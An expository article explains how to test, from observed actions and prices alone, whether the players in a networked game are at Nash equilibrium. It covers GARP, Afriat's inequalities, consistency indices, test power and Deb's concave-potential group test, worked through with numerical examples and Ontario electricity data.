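# Inferring from Observed Actions Whether Players in a Networked Game Are at Equilibrium

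## What is observed and what has to be inferred

In game theory, a game is a situation in which the participants, called players, affect one another's results, so each has to consider what the others are doing when it chooses. A player can be a bidder in an auction, a firm, an account on a social network or a computer program. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if each one's choice is the best open to it, given what the rest are doing. Textbooks mostly derive the equilibrium from what each player stands to gain, but a record of real behaviour usually leaves that out, so an analyst has to infer from the players' actions whether they were at equilibrium.

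Ontario's electricity operator publishes the price of power and the amount consumed by each of ten zones, including Toronto, Ottawa and Niagara. In *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015) took 79 days of these figures, starting in January 2014, and treated each zone as a player. They split each day at noon and recorded the average price and each zone's consumption for each half. No one publishes how much Toronto valued a kilowatt-hour at a given time, or whether that value depended on how much Ottawa was using, so both have to be inferred.

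### The record

Ontario and every later case use the same notation. There are n players and T rounds. In round t the players respond to an external signal p_t, such as a price, which the analyst also sees. Some papers call this signal a probe. Player i then takes an action x_t^i, and x_t^−i denotes the actions of everyone else. In Ontario, n is 10 and T is 79. The signal p_t consists of two prices and each action consists of two amounts of power, so the record contains 22 numbers per day and 1,738 in total.

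The zone's bill for the day is the sum of each price times the matching amount. The tests treat this bill as a budget, so the player's alternatives are all the combinations of amounts that would have cost no more. Suppose power costs 3 cents a unit in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and a zone uses 4 units in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. It spends 24 cents. It could have used 2 units and then 3 for the same money, so its choice is a small piece of evidence about what it prefers.

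This use of the data rests on two assumptions. The first is that each zone behaves like one player with one set of preferences. A zone's figure is a total across all its homes and businesses, and nothing in the data guarantees that such a total behaves this way. The second is that the price is external, but Gharehshiran and colleagues note that the wholesale price in Ontario depends partly on consumers' behaviour.

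### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A player's payoff is a number that measures how well it does. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a payoff function as a rule that assigns such a number to every combination of all the players' actions, so that one player's payoff can depend on what another does. Take two firms that sell competing products. Firm 1 produces x units, firm 2 produces y, and firm 1's payoff is

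9x − x²/2 − xy/2.

The last term is the amount by which firm 2's output reduces firm 1's payoff. Firm 2's payoff has the same form, 9y − y²/2 − xy/2.

A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. For firm 1 that is x = 9 − y/2, so if firm 2 produces 4 units, firm 1 does best by producing 7. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) shows that a wide range of games share this form, in which a player starts from the amount it would choose on its own, here 9, and adjusts it by a weighted sum of its neighbors' actions.

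At a Nash equilibrium, all the best-response formulas hold at once. Solving x = 9 − y/2 and y = 9 − x/2 gives 6 units each, and each firm earns 18. If firm 1 alone moved to 7 units, it would earn 17.5. Both firms would earn more, 20.25 each, if they each produced 4.5 units, but then either could earn still more by raising its own output.

In a pure equilibrium, every player picks a definite action. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player chooses at random, with fixed probabilities that are a best response to the other players' strategies. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. In one of his examples, two players each choose between two actions, and both gain 1 if they match and lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either action is a pure equilibrium, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player tosses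 a fair coin. Against a player who tosses a coin, both actions yield −4.5 on average, so the other player can do no better than to toss a coin too. An analyst who sees the two players fail to match in one round therefore cannot conclude from that round that they are out of equilibrium.

*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) defines a networked game as one in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its direct neighbours, the players it is linked to. For example, suppose three firms are in a line, so that the middle one competes with both of the others and the outer two do not compete with each other. If each firm has the payoff formula above, with its neighbours' total output in place of y, then in equilibrium the outer firms produce 9 units each and the middle firm produces nothing, because its best response is 9 minus half of 18. The firms differ only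 in their position, but an analyst who did not know the network could easily attribute the zero to high costs or a lack of interest.

The last definition is the potential game, in which a single function, the potential, rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing its action alone. For the two firms the function

9x + 9y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2

does the job. It equals 54 at the equilibrium. When firm 1 moves from 6 to 7, its payoff drops by 0.5 and the potential drops by 0.5 as well. Because the amounts agree and not only the directions, this is an exact potential. Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, gives the condition for smooth payoffs: the effect of your action on my gain from doing a little more has to equal the effect of my action on yours. If firm 2's output hurt firm 1 and firm 1's did nothing to firm 2, no exact potential would exist.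 Deb's own illustration is two households, the Smiths and the Joneses, who care equally about status but may get different enjoyment from what they buy.

Requiring the game to be a potential game is a real restriction, though many games on networks meet it. In a stag hunt, for example, cooperating gives the highest payoff only if enough neighbours cooperate too. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) proves that a stag hunt between neighbours is an exact potential game on any network. Potential games appeal to analysts because one unknown function replaces n unknown payoff functions. If that function is also smooth and concave (dome-shaped), the pure equilibria are exactly the points where it is highest.

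### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the two firms have produced 7 and 6 units. Whether they were at equilibrium depends on which of three things the analyst means.

One question is whether the record fits some equilibrium of some game, and it does. If firm 1 would produce 10 units on its own, rather than 9, and firm 2 would produce 9.5, then their observed outputs of 7 and 6 are best responses to each other. An analyst who does not know the payoffs can assume these figures. Rationalising the observed actions means finding payoffs that would make them optimal, which is too easy unless the payoffs are restricted. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that a constant payoff makes any action optimal. The tests exclude that case by assuming that players prefer more to less.

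Even then, the record rules out little. Deb reports that if a player's payoff may depend on the others' actions in any way, the player's choices only have to be consistent across rounds in which everyone else did exactly the same thing. In Ontario, checking this would require two days on which nine other zones used identical amounts of power, morning and afternoon. Such days hardly ever occur, so almost any record would pass. A usable test has to narrow the class of games. Deb, and after him Gharehshiran and colleagues, require a concave potential. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) instead test for games with monotone best responses, such as those in which a player always wants to do more when the others do more, or always less. A pass means that some game in the chosen class fits the record, not that the players were playing that game.

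The analyst may instead want to know whether the record fits one particular equilibrium. This requires knowing the payoffs, or at least the equilibrium actions. If both firms are known to have the original formula, the equilibrium is 6 and 6, and an accurate record of 7 and 6 contradicts it. In games with several equilibria, a record can fit one and contradict another. Jackson and Zenou describe a game in which people can buy a book or borrow it from a neighbour who has bought it. If four people are each linked only to a fifth, one equilibrium is for the fifth to buy the book and the four to borrow it, and another is for the four to buy and the fifth to borrow. The payoff functions and the network are the same in both equilibria, but each person's choice differs.

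Identifying which player deviated is a separate task. Firm 1 deviated from the equilibrium of 6 and 6 by producing 7 units. But firm 2 was not playing a best response either, since it should have produced 5.5 in response to 7. Checking each player's best response would therefore flag both firms, and only a comparison with the equilibrium quantities singles out firm 1.

*Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) examines how far such a comparison can go. In its main example, Alice and Bob take turns to report the toss of a fair coin. Heads moves a marker one step right and tails moves it one step left, and if both report honestly, the marker is certain to return to its starting point eventually. Suppose it never does. Each player sees the other's reports before making the next one, so a cheat can react to the honest player and avoid any obvious bias towards heads. An observer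 who sees only the endless record of reports can still identify the cheat with probability one. More generally, if honest play by n players misses its target with probability less than ε, some rule for assigning blame accuses an innocent player with probability at most 2√((n − 1)ε). With ε at one in ten thousand, that is 2% for two players and 6% for ten. The argument does not use payoffs, but it requires that the prescribed behaviour is known exactly and that only one player deviates.

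If the ten Ontario zones had failed the group test, the analyst would have learned that the record fits no equilibrium in the chosen class, but could not have traced the failure to any one zone. Testing the zones one at a time would not solve this, because each zone's raw figures fail the test for a player choosing on its own, even though the ten together pass the test for a game with a concave potential.

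What the analyst can find out therefore depends on what is known at the start.

| Payoffs | Network | External signal | What the analyst can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | Analyst only observes it | Whether the record fits some equilibrium, within a restricted class of games |
| Unknown | Known | Analyst only observes it | The same, with a stricter test |
| Unknown | Known or unknown | Analyst chooses it | The same, with fewer groups passing by luck |
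| Known | Known | Either | Whether the record fits a given equilibrium, and which players had a better action open to them |
| Not needed if the prescribed behaviour is known | Not needed | Not needed | Who departed, if only one player did |

Knowing the network makes the test stricter because a player's choices then have to be consistent whenever its neighbours repeat the same actions, even if other players act differently. The analyst would have more comparable days for a zone with one neighbour than for a zone with nine.

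### Two ways to be wrong

Real records contain errors, such as a faulty meter reading or a firm's misreported output, and these alone can make players who were at equilibrium fail a test. Players who ignore each other can also pass by luck, especially if the record is short. Statisticians therefore test whether the data are strong enough to reject a hypothesis, which here is usually that the true actions, before any measurement error, came from equilibrium play.

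A Type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, which is one minus the probability of a Type II error. If 900 of 1,000 groups of players are at equilibrium, a test of whether a group is at equilibrium, with a 5% chance of a Type I error and a power of 70%, will on average reject the hypothesis for 45 of those 900 groups. It will also reject it for 70 of the 100 groups that are not at equilibrium and make a Type II error on the other 30. So 45 of its 115 rejections, or 39%, are mistakes, although its Type I error rate is only 5%.

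The test that Gharehshiran and colleagues built for noisy records limits the rate of Type I errors but not of Type II errors. The analyst sets the maximum Type I error rate in advance, and a theorem guarantees it if the analyst knows the statistical properties of the noise. An analyst who controls the external signal can reduce Type II errors by choosing signals that make non-equilibrium behaviour easier to detect, but one who only observes prices has to accept whatever power those prices give the test.

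Which error does more harm depends on whether equilibrium is the innocent or the suspicious behaviour. For a competition authority, equilibrium is usually innocent. The two firms producing 6 units each are competing, and if both cut output to 4.5, the authority has reason to look for an agreement between them. But firms that meet repeatedly can hold output down by punishing any firm that produces more, and that arrangement can itself be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The analyst therefore has to specify the game before judging whether the firms are at equilibrium.

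In other uses, equilibrium is a warning sign. Krishnamurthy wants to find out whether an adversary's radar is adapting intelligently to the aircraft it tracks, and takes consistent, payoff-maximising responses as evidence that it is. In a simulated social network, Gharehshiran and colleagues modelled malicious accounts as the equilibrium players and ordinary users as people who act at random. A Type I error there lets a malicious group through, and a Type II error treats ordinary users as malicious. The guaranteed ceiling applies only to Type I errors, so the rate at which ordinary users are treated as malicious has no guaranteed limit.

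## Testing one player's choices for consistency

The simplest test covers a single player whose payoff depends only on its own action. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people prefer from what they buy, an idea known as revealed preference. If a shopper takes one basket when another cost no more, we can infer that they prefer the first without knowing their payoffs. As *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) recounts, Sydney Afriat found in 1967 the exact condition under which a finite record of prices and choices is consistent with maximising some payoff, and in 1982 Hal Varian gave a fast way to check it.

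Suppose players A and B each buy some amount of two goods in two rounds. The unit prices of the first and second goods are (1, 2) in round 1 and (2, 1) in round 2. Player A buys (2, 0) and then (0, 2), spending 2 each time. In each round, A's choice from the other round would have cost 4, which is more than A spent. A therefore never had both options available, so its choices cannot contradict each other.

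Player B buys (0, 1) in round 1 and (1, 0) in round 2. It also spends 2 each time, but each bundle would have cost only 1 in the other round. In round 1, B could have bought (1, 0) and had money left for a little more of both goods, so if more is better, it must strictly prefer (0, 1). By the same reasoning, round 2 shows that it strictly prefers (1, 0), so no payoff under which more is better can explain both choices.

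### Cycles

Let x_t be the player's choice in round t and p_t the prices in that round, so that p_t·x_s is what the choice from round s would have cost at round t's prices. The player reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, and a strict preference if x_s would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one. It allows a cycle with no strict preference because the player may be indifferent between the options.

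A cycle can involve more than two rounds. Suppose a player buys one unit of a different good in each of three rounds:

| Round | Prices of goods 1, 2, 3 | Bought | Cheaper good passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | good 1 | good 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | good 2 | good 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2 | good 3 | good 1 |

No two of these rounds contradict each other, but together they put good 1 above good 2, good 2 above good 3 and good 3 above good 1. Such a cycle requires at least three goods. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) report in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that with only two goods, a record in which no two rounds contradict each other has no cycles of three or more rounds either.

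### Afriat's inequalities

Afriat's theorem replaces the search for cycles with a search for numbers. A record satisfies GARP exactly when the analyst can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each round such that, for every pair of rounds s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

Here u_t is the payoff from the choice in round t, and λ_t is the extra payoff that one more unit of money would have brought in that round. Krishnamurthy derives the inequality for a smooth, concave payoff. At the best affordable option, the payoff rises in each direction at a rate of λ_t times the price. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and the right-hand side is the tangent's height at x_s.

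If a solution exists, there can be no forbidden cycles. When the player revealed a preference for x_t over x_s, the bracket is zero or negative, so u_s is at most u_t. If the preference was strict, u_s is less than u_t. A forbidden cycle would therefore make some u lower than itself. For player B, the two inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

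Dziewulski and his co-authors prove the converse by sorting the choices into levels. The top level holds the choices that no other choice beats, and each of them gets u = 0 and λ = 1. On each lower level, the analyst first sets u low enough to satisfy the inequalities for the rounds above, then sets λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities for its own round. A large enough λ always exists because every choice on a higher level would have cost more than the player spent in the lower round. The inequalities also hold between choices on the same level, because GARP ensures that neither was cheaper when the player bought the other.

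Suppose player A has a third round, in which both goods cost 1 and A buys (1, 0). A could have afforded that option in both earlier rounds, so it goes on the lower level and A's first two choices go on the top level. The round 1 inequality requires u_3 ≤ 0 + (1 − 2), so we can set u_3 = −1. The round 3 inequality then requires 0 ≤ −1 + λ_3, so λ_3 = 1 works.

An analyst can check a long record in two ways. The first is to mark every revealed preference in a T-by-T table, then add the implied ones. If the player prefers i to k and k to j, the analyst also marks i as preferred to j. The record fails if some i is marked as preferred to j but the player strictly preferred j to i. This method takes about T³ steps, or roughly 493,000 for the 79 days of the Ontario record, and shows which rounds conflict. The second is to give Afriat's inequalities to a linear-programming solver, which returns the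 numbers needed to build a payoff function. The problem has T² constraints and 2T unknowns, or 6,241 and 158 for Ontario. Multiplying every u and λ by the same positive number doesn't affect whether the inequalities hold, so the analyst can replace the condition that λ is positive with λ ≥ 1, which solvers handle more easily.

### The payoff function and its limits

Given a solution, the payoff of any option x is the smallest value, over all rounds t, of

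u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t).

The expressions for A's three rounds are a + 2b − 2, 2a + b − 2 and a + b − 2, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. The last is never larger than the others, so it is the payoff. A's behaviour fits a player that wants as many units as possible, regardless of which good they are.

Only the payoff's ordering of the options has meaning. Doubling a + b, or squaring it, would lead to the same choices, so the analyst cannot say that A likes one option twice as much as another. The recorded choices determine only part of the ordering. The payoff 3a + 2b also explains all three of A's choices, but it ranks (2, 0) above (0, 2), whereas a + b ranks them equally. Every payoff that fits must rank (2, 0) above (1, 0), because A chose (2, 0) when (1, 0) was cheaper.

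The theorem also assumes that players can buy any fraction of a unit. Dziewulski and his co-authors show why this matters with an example in whole units. At prices of (3, 2) and then (2, 3), a player buys one unit of the more expensive good each time. This violates GARP, but a player who values both goods equally loses nothing, because the 1 it would save by buying the cheaper good cannot buy another unit. The whole-unit restriction does not excuse Player B's violation, because the money it would have saved could have bought a second unit of the cheaper good. Nor does it excuse the violation in the example if the player can spend the savings on something divisible, even if the analyst never sees that purchase.

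### How badly a record fails

As He and Hu emphasise, GARP depends only on which options cost more, not on how much more. If B's prices were (1, 1.01) and then (1.01, 1), its choices would still fail, though it would be overpaying by only 1%. Economists therefore use indices to measure the size of a violation.

Afriat's efficiency index allows for small savings. For a fraction e, an alternative counts against the player only if it would have cost at most e times what the player spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which there are no violations. B's alternatives cost 1 when it spent 2, so they count for any e of 0.5 or more, and B's index is 0.5. In at least one round, B could have achieved the same payoff for half the money. With the 1% difference, the index would be about 0.99.

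Varian's index allows a different fraction in each round and then combines them, so the measured inconsistency is smaller when only a few rounds cause it. Discounting one of B's two choices is enough to break its cycle. The fractions are then close to 0.5 in one round and 1 in the other, and the average waste is 25% rather than 50%. The result depends on how the analyst chooses to combine the fractions.

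The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of rounds that the analyst can keep without a violation. B's index is 0.5 because either round passes on its own, and it would still be 0.5 if B overpaid by only 1%. The index is also hard to compute for long records. A method by He and Hu found it in 33 seconds on average for 119 simulated records of nearly consistent choices, some with 1,000 rounds. The method did not finish within an hour for random choices among five goods over 500 rounds or more.

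Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index can both give a perfect score only to records that pass and change gradually as the data change, though an analyst would want both. In their example, the player buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) in round 1 and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) in round 2, spending 12 each time. The second choice would have cost 9 in round 1, and the first would have cost exactly 12 in round 2, so the record fails. Changing the first choice to (3.9, 4.2) raises its round 2 cost to 12.3, and the record passes. Afriat's index is 1 in both cases, but the Houtman-Maks index jumps from 0.5 to 1. Chen and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two kinds of index. With measurement noise, an analyst often cannot tell which side of such a boundary the true record is on.

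### Power against random choice

A passed the test in its two original rounds, but this is weak evidence of consistent preferences because most pairs of choices would have passed. Suppose a player with an income of 2 picks a point at random along each budget line, which contains the options that use up its income. The first line runs from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the second from (1, 0) to (0, 2), and they cross at (2/3, 2/3). The player fails only if each choice was also affordable in the other round. A third of each line meets this condition, so the player fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which means the test has a power of about 11% against random choice.

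The test's power depends on how the lines cross. If the player had 3.9 to spend in round 2, the lines would barely cross, and a player choosing at random would fail the test less than 1% of the time. With 5 to spend, the lines would not cross at all, and no choices could fail.

According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), Gary Becker introduced random choice as a benchmark in 1962, and Stephen Bronars used it in 1987 to measure how often tests detect such behaviour. Later researchers made the benchmark more realistic by drawing the random choices from those that people actually make. A test that is powerful against random choice can still miss other kinds of behaviour. For example, a player who spends half its money on each good out of habit will always pass, because a player whose payoff is a × b would do the same.

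Adding goods can make random choices much more likely to pass the test. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that with a fixed number of rounds and prices that keep varying, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires the player, in at least one round, to concentrate its spending on goods that were relatively cheap in another round, which rarely happens when spending is spread randomly over many goods. In simulations based on grocery prices paid by Denver households, more than 90% of random records passed with ten rounds and nine goods. With 50 rounds, the share reached 95% by 20 goods.

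The test's power can rise as goods are added. In He and Hu's random records of 200 rounds, with prices only between 1 and 2, the analyst could keep 52% of the rounds with two goods but only 41% with five. These figures also provide a baseline for the Houtman-Maks index, since a player for whom the analyst can keep half the rounds may be no more consistent than one choosing at random.

A test can regain power by testing a narrower hypothesis. Crawford and Tian found that practically every random record with 24 goods and ten rounds passed. When they also required consistent choices within each of six groups of four goods, as if the player had a separate payoff for each group, at most 7% passed. But a failure may then mean only that the player does not group the goods that way.

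### When the payoff depends on other players

The test assumes that the player has the same payoff function in every round. In a networked game, a neighbour's action can change what an option is worth to the player, so the test can reject a player whose choices are consistent or pass one whose choices are not.

Suppose the two goods are hours of calls on two phone networks, and B has one friend, who uses the second network in round 1 and the first in round 2. An hour on the friend's network is worth 3 to B, and an hour on the other is worth 1. In round 1, B can buy either one hour on the friend's network or two hours on the cheaper one, which are worth 2 in total. B buys the hour on the friend's network, and in round 2 again pays more to be on the friend's network. Both choices are best responses, but B fails GARP with an efficiency index of 0.5.

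If A has the same friend and the same payoffs, it buys two hours on the wrong network in each round. It earns 2 each time when it could have earned 3, so it passes the consistency test without ever playing a best response.

The friend switched networks between the two rounds, so comparing only rounds in which the friend made the same choice would leave nothing to test here.

Because players influence each other, it is also hard to tell why each Ontario zone's raw figures failed the test. A zone may have had inconsistent preferences, or it may have responded consistently to what the other zones were doing, and its own record isn't enough to determine which. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2018), in *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing*, point to similar influence among people who post ratings online, and present a version of Afriat's theorem for several players, the group test,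 which examines all the players' choices together.

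## Testing a group for equilibrium when payoffs are unknown

A record of play passes the group test if some set of payoff functions, one per player, would make every action in the record a best response to the others' actions in the same round. How many records pass depends on how the analyst allows the others' actions to affect a player's payoff.

### Payoffs that depend on the others in any way

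If a player's payoff can depend on the other players' actions in any way, equilibrium requires the player's choices to satisfy GARP only across rounds in which none of the others changed what they did. Deb (2008), in *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption*, proved that if every player meets this condition, some set of payoffs makes the whole record consistent with equilibrium.

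In one of his examples, player B chooses (0, 1) and then (1, 0), while its partner buys (0, 1) both times. The partner's behaviour cannot explain B's contradictory choices, so the record fits no equilibrium. But if the partner had bought 1.01 units instead of 1 in round 2, the two rounds would no longer be comparable, and the record would pass the test.

The inequalities show why such a small change is enough. For each player i, the analyst now needs numbers that satisfy

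u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s^i − x_t^i) + μ_t·(x_s^−i − x_t^−i).

The first two terms on the right are Afriat's. The last term measures how much player i gains or loses when the others change their actions, with μ_t as the rate of gain. Player i's purchases show how it values its own goods because it chose them, but it did not choose the others' actions, so the record contains no information about μ_t and the analyst can set it freely. Deb's proof adds a curved function of the others' actions to the payoff, which creates slack in the inequality for any two rounds in which those actions differ.

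If the analyst sees only the players' incomes and the group's total purchases, even this weak condition no longer applies, because everyone could have bought something slightly different in every round. Requiring the game to have a potential does not help much by itself either. Deb proved that with two rounds, any record that fits some equilibrium also fits an equilibrium of a potential game.

### Adding a concave potential

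The remedy in Deb's 2009 paper is to require that the potential be concave in all the players' actions taken together. A record then fits equilibrium exactly when the analyst can find a number V_t for each round, and a positive weight λ_t^i for each player in each round, such that for every pair of rounds s and t,

V_s ≤ V_t + Σ_i λ_t^i p_t·(x_s^i − x_t^i).

Here V_t is the value of the potential in round t, and λ_t^i is how much the potential would rise if player i had one more unit of money to spend. With a single player, these are Afriat's inequalities.

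To see where they come from, suppose the players are at equilibrium in round t. Each player's action then maximises V over what that player could afford, given the others' actions. If V is smooth, its partial derivative with respect to player i's quantity of a good equals λ_t^i times the good's price if i buys the good. If i does not buy it, the derivative is at most λ_t^i times the price.

These conditions hold for all n players, so together they limit how fast V can rise when several players move at once. In the unrestricted case, the analyst could freely choose how player i reacts to player j's purchases. The conditions restrict that choice because the same function V describes both players, and j's own purchases show how V responds to them. Since V is concave, it never rises above its tangent at round t's actions, and the right-hand side of the inequality is at least as high as that tangent's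 value at round s's actions.

The converse is a construction. Given a solution, define V for any combination of actions as the smallest value, over all rounds t, of

V_t + Σ_i λ_t^i p_t·(x^i − x_t^i),

and let this function be every player's payoff. Suppose that in round t one player switches to something else it could have afforded. In the expression for round t, the other players' terms are zero and the switching player's term is zero or negative, so V cannot exceed V_t. No one gains by switching, so the record fits equilibrium.

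The test is a linear program. As Gharehshiran and colleagues note, it has T² constraints and (n + 1)T unknowns, since each round has one V and n weights. The test for Ontario has as many constraints as the test for a single zone, but 869 unknowns instead of 158. Adding a player adds unknowns but no constraints, which hints that larger groups pass more easily.

### One group that passes and one that fails

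Deb gives two examples in which the analyst knows the prices, each player's income and the group's total purchases, but not who bought what. Prices are (1, 2) in round 1 and (2, 1) in round 2.

In the first example, player 1 spends 14 in each round and player 2 spends 1. Together they buy (3, 6) and then (6, 3). They could have divided these totals as follows:

| | Buys in round 1 | Buys in round 2 | Spends each time | Cost of its other choice |
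|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | 14 | 10 |
| Player 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Player 1 fails GARP and would fail it under any other division of the totals. In each round, player 1 could have saved 4 by making its other choice, while player 2 would have paid 1 more by making its other choice. Weighting player 1 by 1/4 and player 2 by 1 makes the sum in each inequality −1 + 1 = 0, so V_1 = V_2 is a solution and the group passes.

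In the second example, each player spends 7 in each round, and together they buy (2, 6) and then (6, 2). If they split everything equally, each buys (1, 3) and then (3, 1), and in each round the bundle it bought in the other round would have cost 5. A different split changes the savings, but both players could still have saved money in both rounds. Both sums are therefore negative whatever the weights. One inequality requires V_2 to be less than V_1 and the other requires V_1 to be less than V_2, so the group fails the test.

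Ordinarily the analyst also sees each player's purchases. Without them, the unknown weights multiply unknown quantities and the problem is no longer linear.

### One consistent player is enough

Players A and B from the single-player test pass as a pair, even though B fails alone. A buys (2, 0) and then (0, 2), at the same prices as in Deb's examples. In each round, the bundle A bought in the other round would have cost 2 more than A spent, while B's would have cost 1 less than B spent. With all weights equal to 1, the sum in each inequality is 2 − 1 = 1, so V_1 = V_2 = 0 is a solution.

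Let G be the pair's total amount of good 1 and H its total amount of good 2. The recovered potential is the smaller of G + 2H − 4 and 2G + H − 4, so A and B behave as if they were pooling their goods and wanted a balance of the two. In round 1, A has two units of good 1, so one unit of good 2 from B is worth as much as the two units of good 1 that B could have bought for the same money. B's choice is therefore a best response, although B was indifferent between the two options.

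When the weights are equal, the sum over players depends only on the group's total purchases, and the inequalities become Afriat's inequalities for a single player who buys the total. Any group whose total satisfies GARP therefore passes, however erratic its members are. A group can also pass when its total violates GARP, as Deb's first group does.

A single consistent player can have the same effect, whatever the other players did. Suppose the left-hand side of that player's Afriat inequalities is smaller than the right-hand side in every comparison between two different rounds. Let the group's V and that player's weights be the numbers that satisfy these inequalities. Let m be the smallest gap between the two sides, and let K be the most that the other players together could have saved by swapping one round's choices for another's. If each of the other players has a weight of m/K, their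 terms lower the right-hand side by at most m, and every inequality still holds.

The smallest gap for A is 2. A group of A and twenty copies of B passes if each copy has a weight of 0.1, because the twenty savings of 1, each multiplied by 0.1, subtract exactly 2 from that gap.

Most players who satisfy GARP can give their group a solution in this way. A strict solution exists unless one of the player's choices would have cost, at another round's prices, exactly what the player spent in that round. With measured prices and quantities, such ties are rare except when a player repeats a choice. The partner who bought (0, 1) twice has such a tie and so cannot give a group with B a solution, but the partner who bought 1.01 units the second time can. The group has a solution if that partner's weight in round 1 is 101 and the other three weights are 1.

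The consistent player's actions differ from round to round, so they identify the round, and the potential can assign the other players whatever preferences they displayed in it. The unrestricted test was so weak for the same reason, and requiring concavity prevents this only when no player is consistent on its own. Ties aside, a group fails only if every member would fail the single-player test, so the group test is never stricter than the most lenient individual test.

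### Power falls as the group grows

With two rounds, a group fails the test only if every player could have saved money in each round by switching to its choice from the other round. If that switch would have cost even one player more in either round, a large enough weight on that player in that round satisfies both inequalities. A player choosing at random along the two budget lines could have saved money in both rounds with probability 1/9, so a group of n players choosing independently fails with probability (1/9)^n. That is 11% for one player, 1.2% for two, 0.14% for three and about one in 3.5 billion for ten.

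Longer records restore some of this power. Suppose the same two price pairs alternate for 20 rounds and every player has 2 to spend each time. A random choice would have cost less at the other prices with probability 1/3. In a given round, this is true of all three players' choices with probability 1/27. The group fails if this happens in at least one odd round and one even round, because those two rounds contradict each other. The chance of failing is (1 − (26/27)^10)², or nearly 10%, and it rises to 72% over 100 rounds.

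These figures are minimums because a solver also finds contradictions that don't appear when comparing only two rounds. For example, one player may have overpaid compared with a second round, and another player compared with a third. Together, the two savings can rule out every choice of weights.

The test has the opposite limit for larger groups, which can pass even if their players choose at random, because a group passes whenever its total does. With ten random players, the probability that a given round's total would have cost less at the other prices is only 3.4%, since individual differences tend to cancel out. If this never happens in the odd rounds, or never in the even rounds, the total satisfies GARP.

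| Players choosing at random | Chance of failing over 2 rounds | Chance of failing over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 97% |
| 2 | 1.2% | at least 47% |
| 3 | 0.14% | at least 9.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 billion | less than 9% |

So 20 rounds are plenty to expose one random player but far too few to expose ten. These figures depend on the prices, so an analyst with a real record would need to repeat the calculation with the prices those players faced. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, raise the same concern about games in general. When players affect each other's payoffs, the set of records that fit can be very large even if some records don't fit, so they checked whether their test could reject real data before recommending it.

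### GARP for every player is not required

Gharehshiran and colleagues present the group test as a theorem with four equivalent statements. Three match Deb's: the record fits equilibrium in a game with a concave potential, the inequalities have a solution, and the formula above gives a potential. The fourth is that every player's own choices satisfy GARP and the actions came from a concave potential game. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles give the same condition.

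The fourth statement cannot be equivalent to the others, because A and B satisfy the inequalities but B violates GARP. Player 1 in the first of Deb's examples also violates GARP, as do the Ontario zones that Gharehshiran and colleagues report as passing together. The second part of the condition also cannot serve as a check, because it assumes what the analyst is trying to find out.

GARP for every player is sufficient for the group to pass, but not necessary. It is sufficient because each player then has a concave payoff that depends only on its own purchases, and the sum of these payoffs is a concave potential. Because it is not necessary, an analyst who used it as a quick preliminary check would reject groups that pass. When Krishnamurthy restated the theorem in 2025, he kept the first three statements and left out the fourth.

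### What a concave potential excludes

The test is lenient, but some groups fail it even though they are playing an equilibrium. In an example from Deb's 2008 paper, two players each make the same choices as B. Each player's payoff is its own amount of good 1 times the other's amount of good 1, plus the same product for good 2. A good is therefore worthless to one player unless the other has it too, just as a phone network is useless to one of two friends if the other doesn't use it.

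In round 1, both players buy one unit of good 2. Neither can do better when the other has only good 2, so this is an equilibrium. In round 2, both buy one unit of good 1, which is an equilibrium for the same reason. The game also has an exact potential, because both players have the same payoff function. Yet the group fails the test, because both players could have saved money in both rounds.

This is because the potential is concave in each player's own purchases but not in both players' purchases together. In round 1, each player has a payoff of 1. If both had bought two units of the cheaper good, each would have had 4, but neither could reach that payoff by changing only their own purchases. The same trap exists in a stag hunt, where no one cooperates because no one else does. If a potential is smooth and concave, every equilibrium maximizes it, so such traps cannot occur. The test therefore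 treats a group stuck on a poor convention as not being at equilibrium.

On a network, concavity also limits how strongly players can affect each other. In the earlier game between competing firms, each extra unit from a neighbour lowers a firm's best response by half a unit. If a central firm competes with four others that do not compete among themselves, the potential is still concave. With five others it is not, even though each link is no stronger than before.

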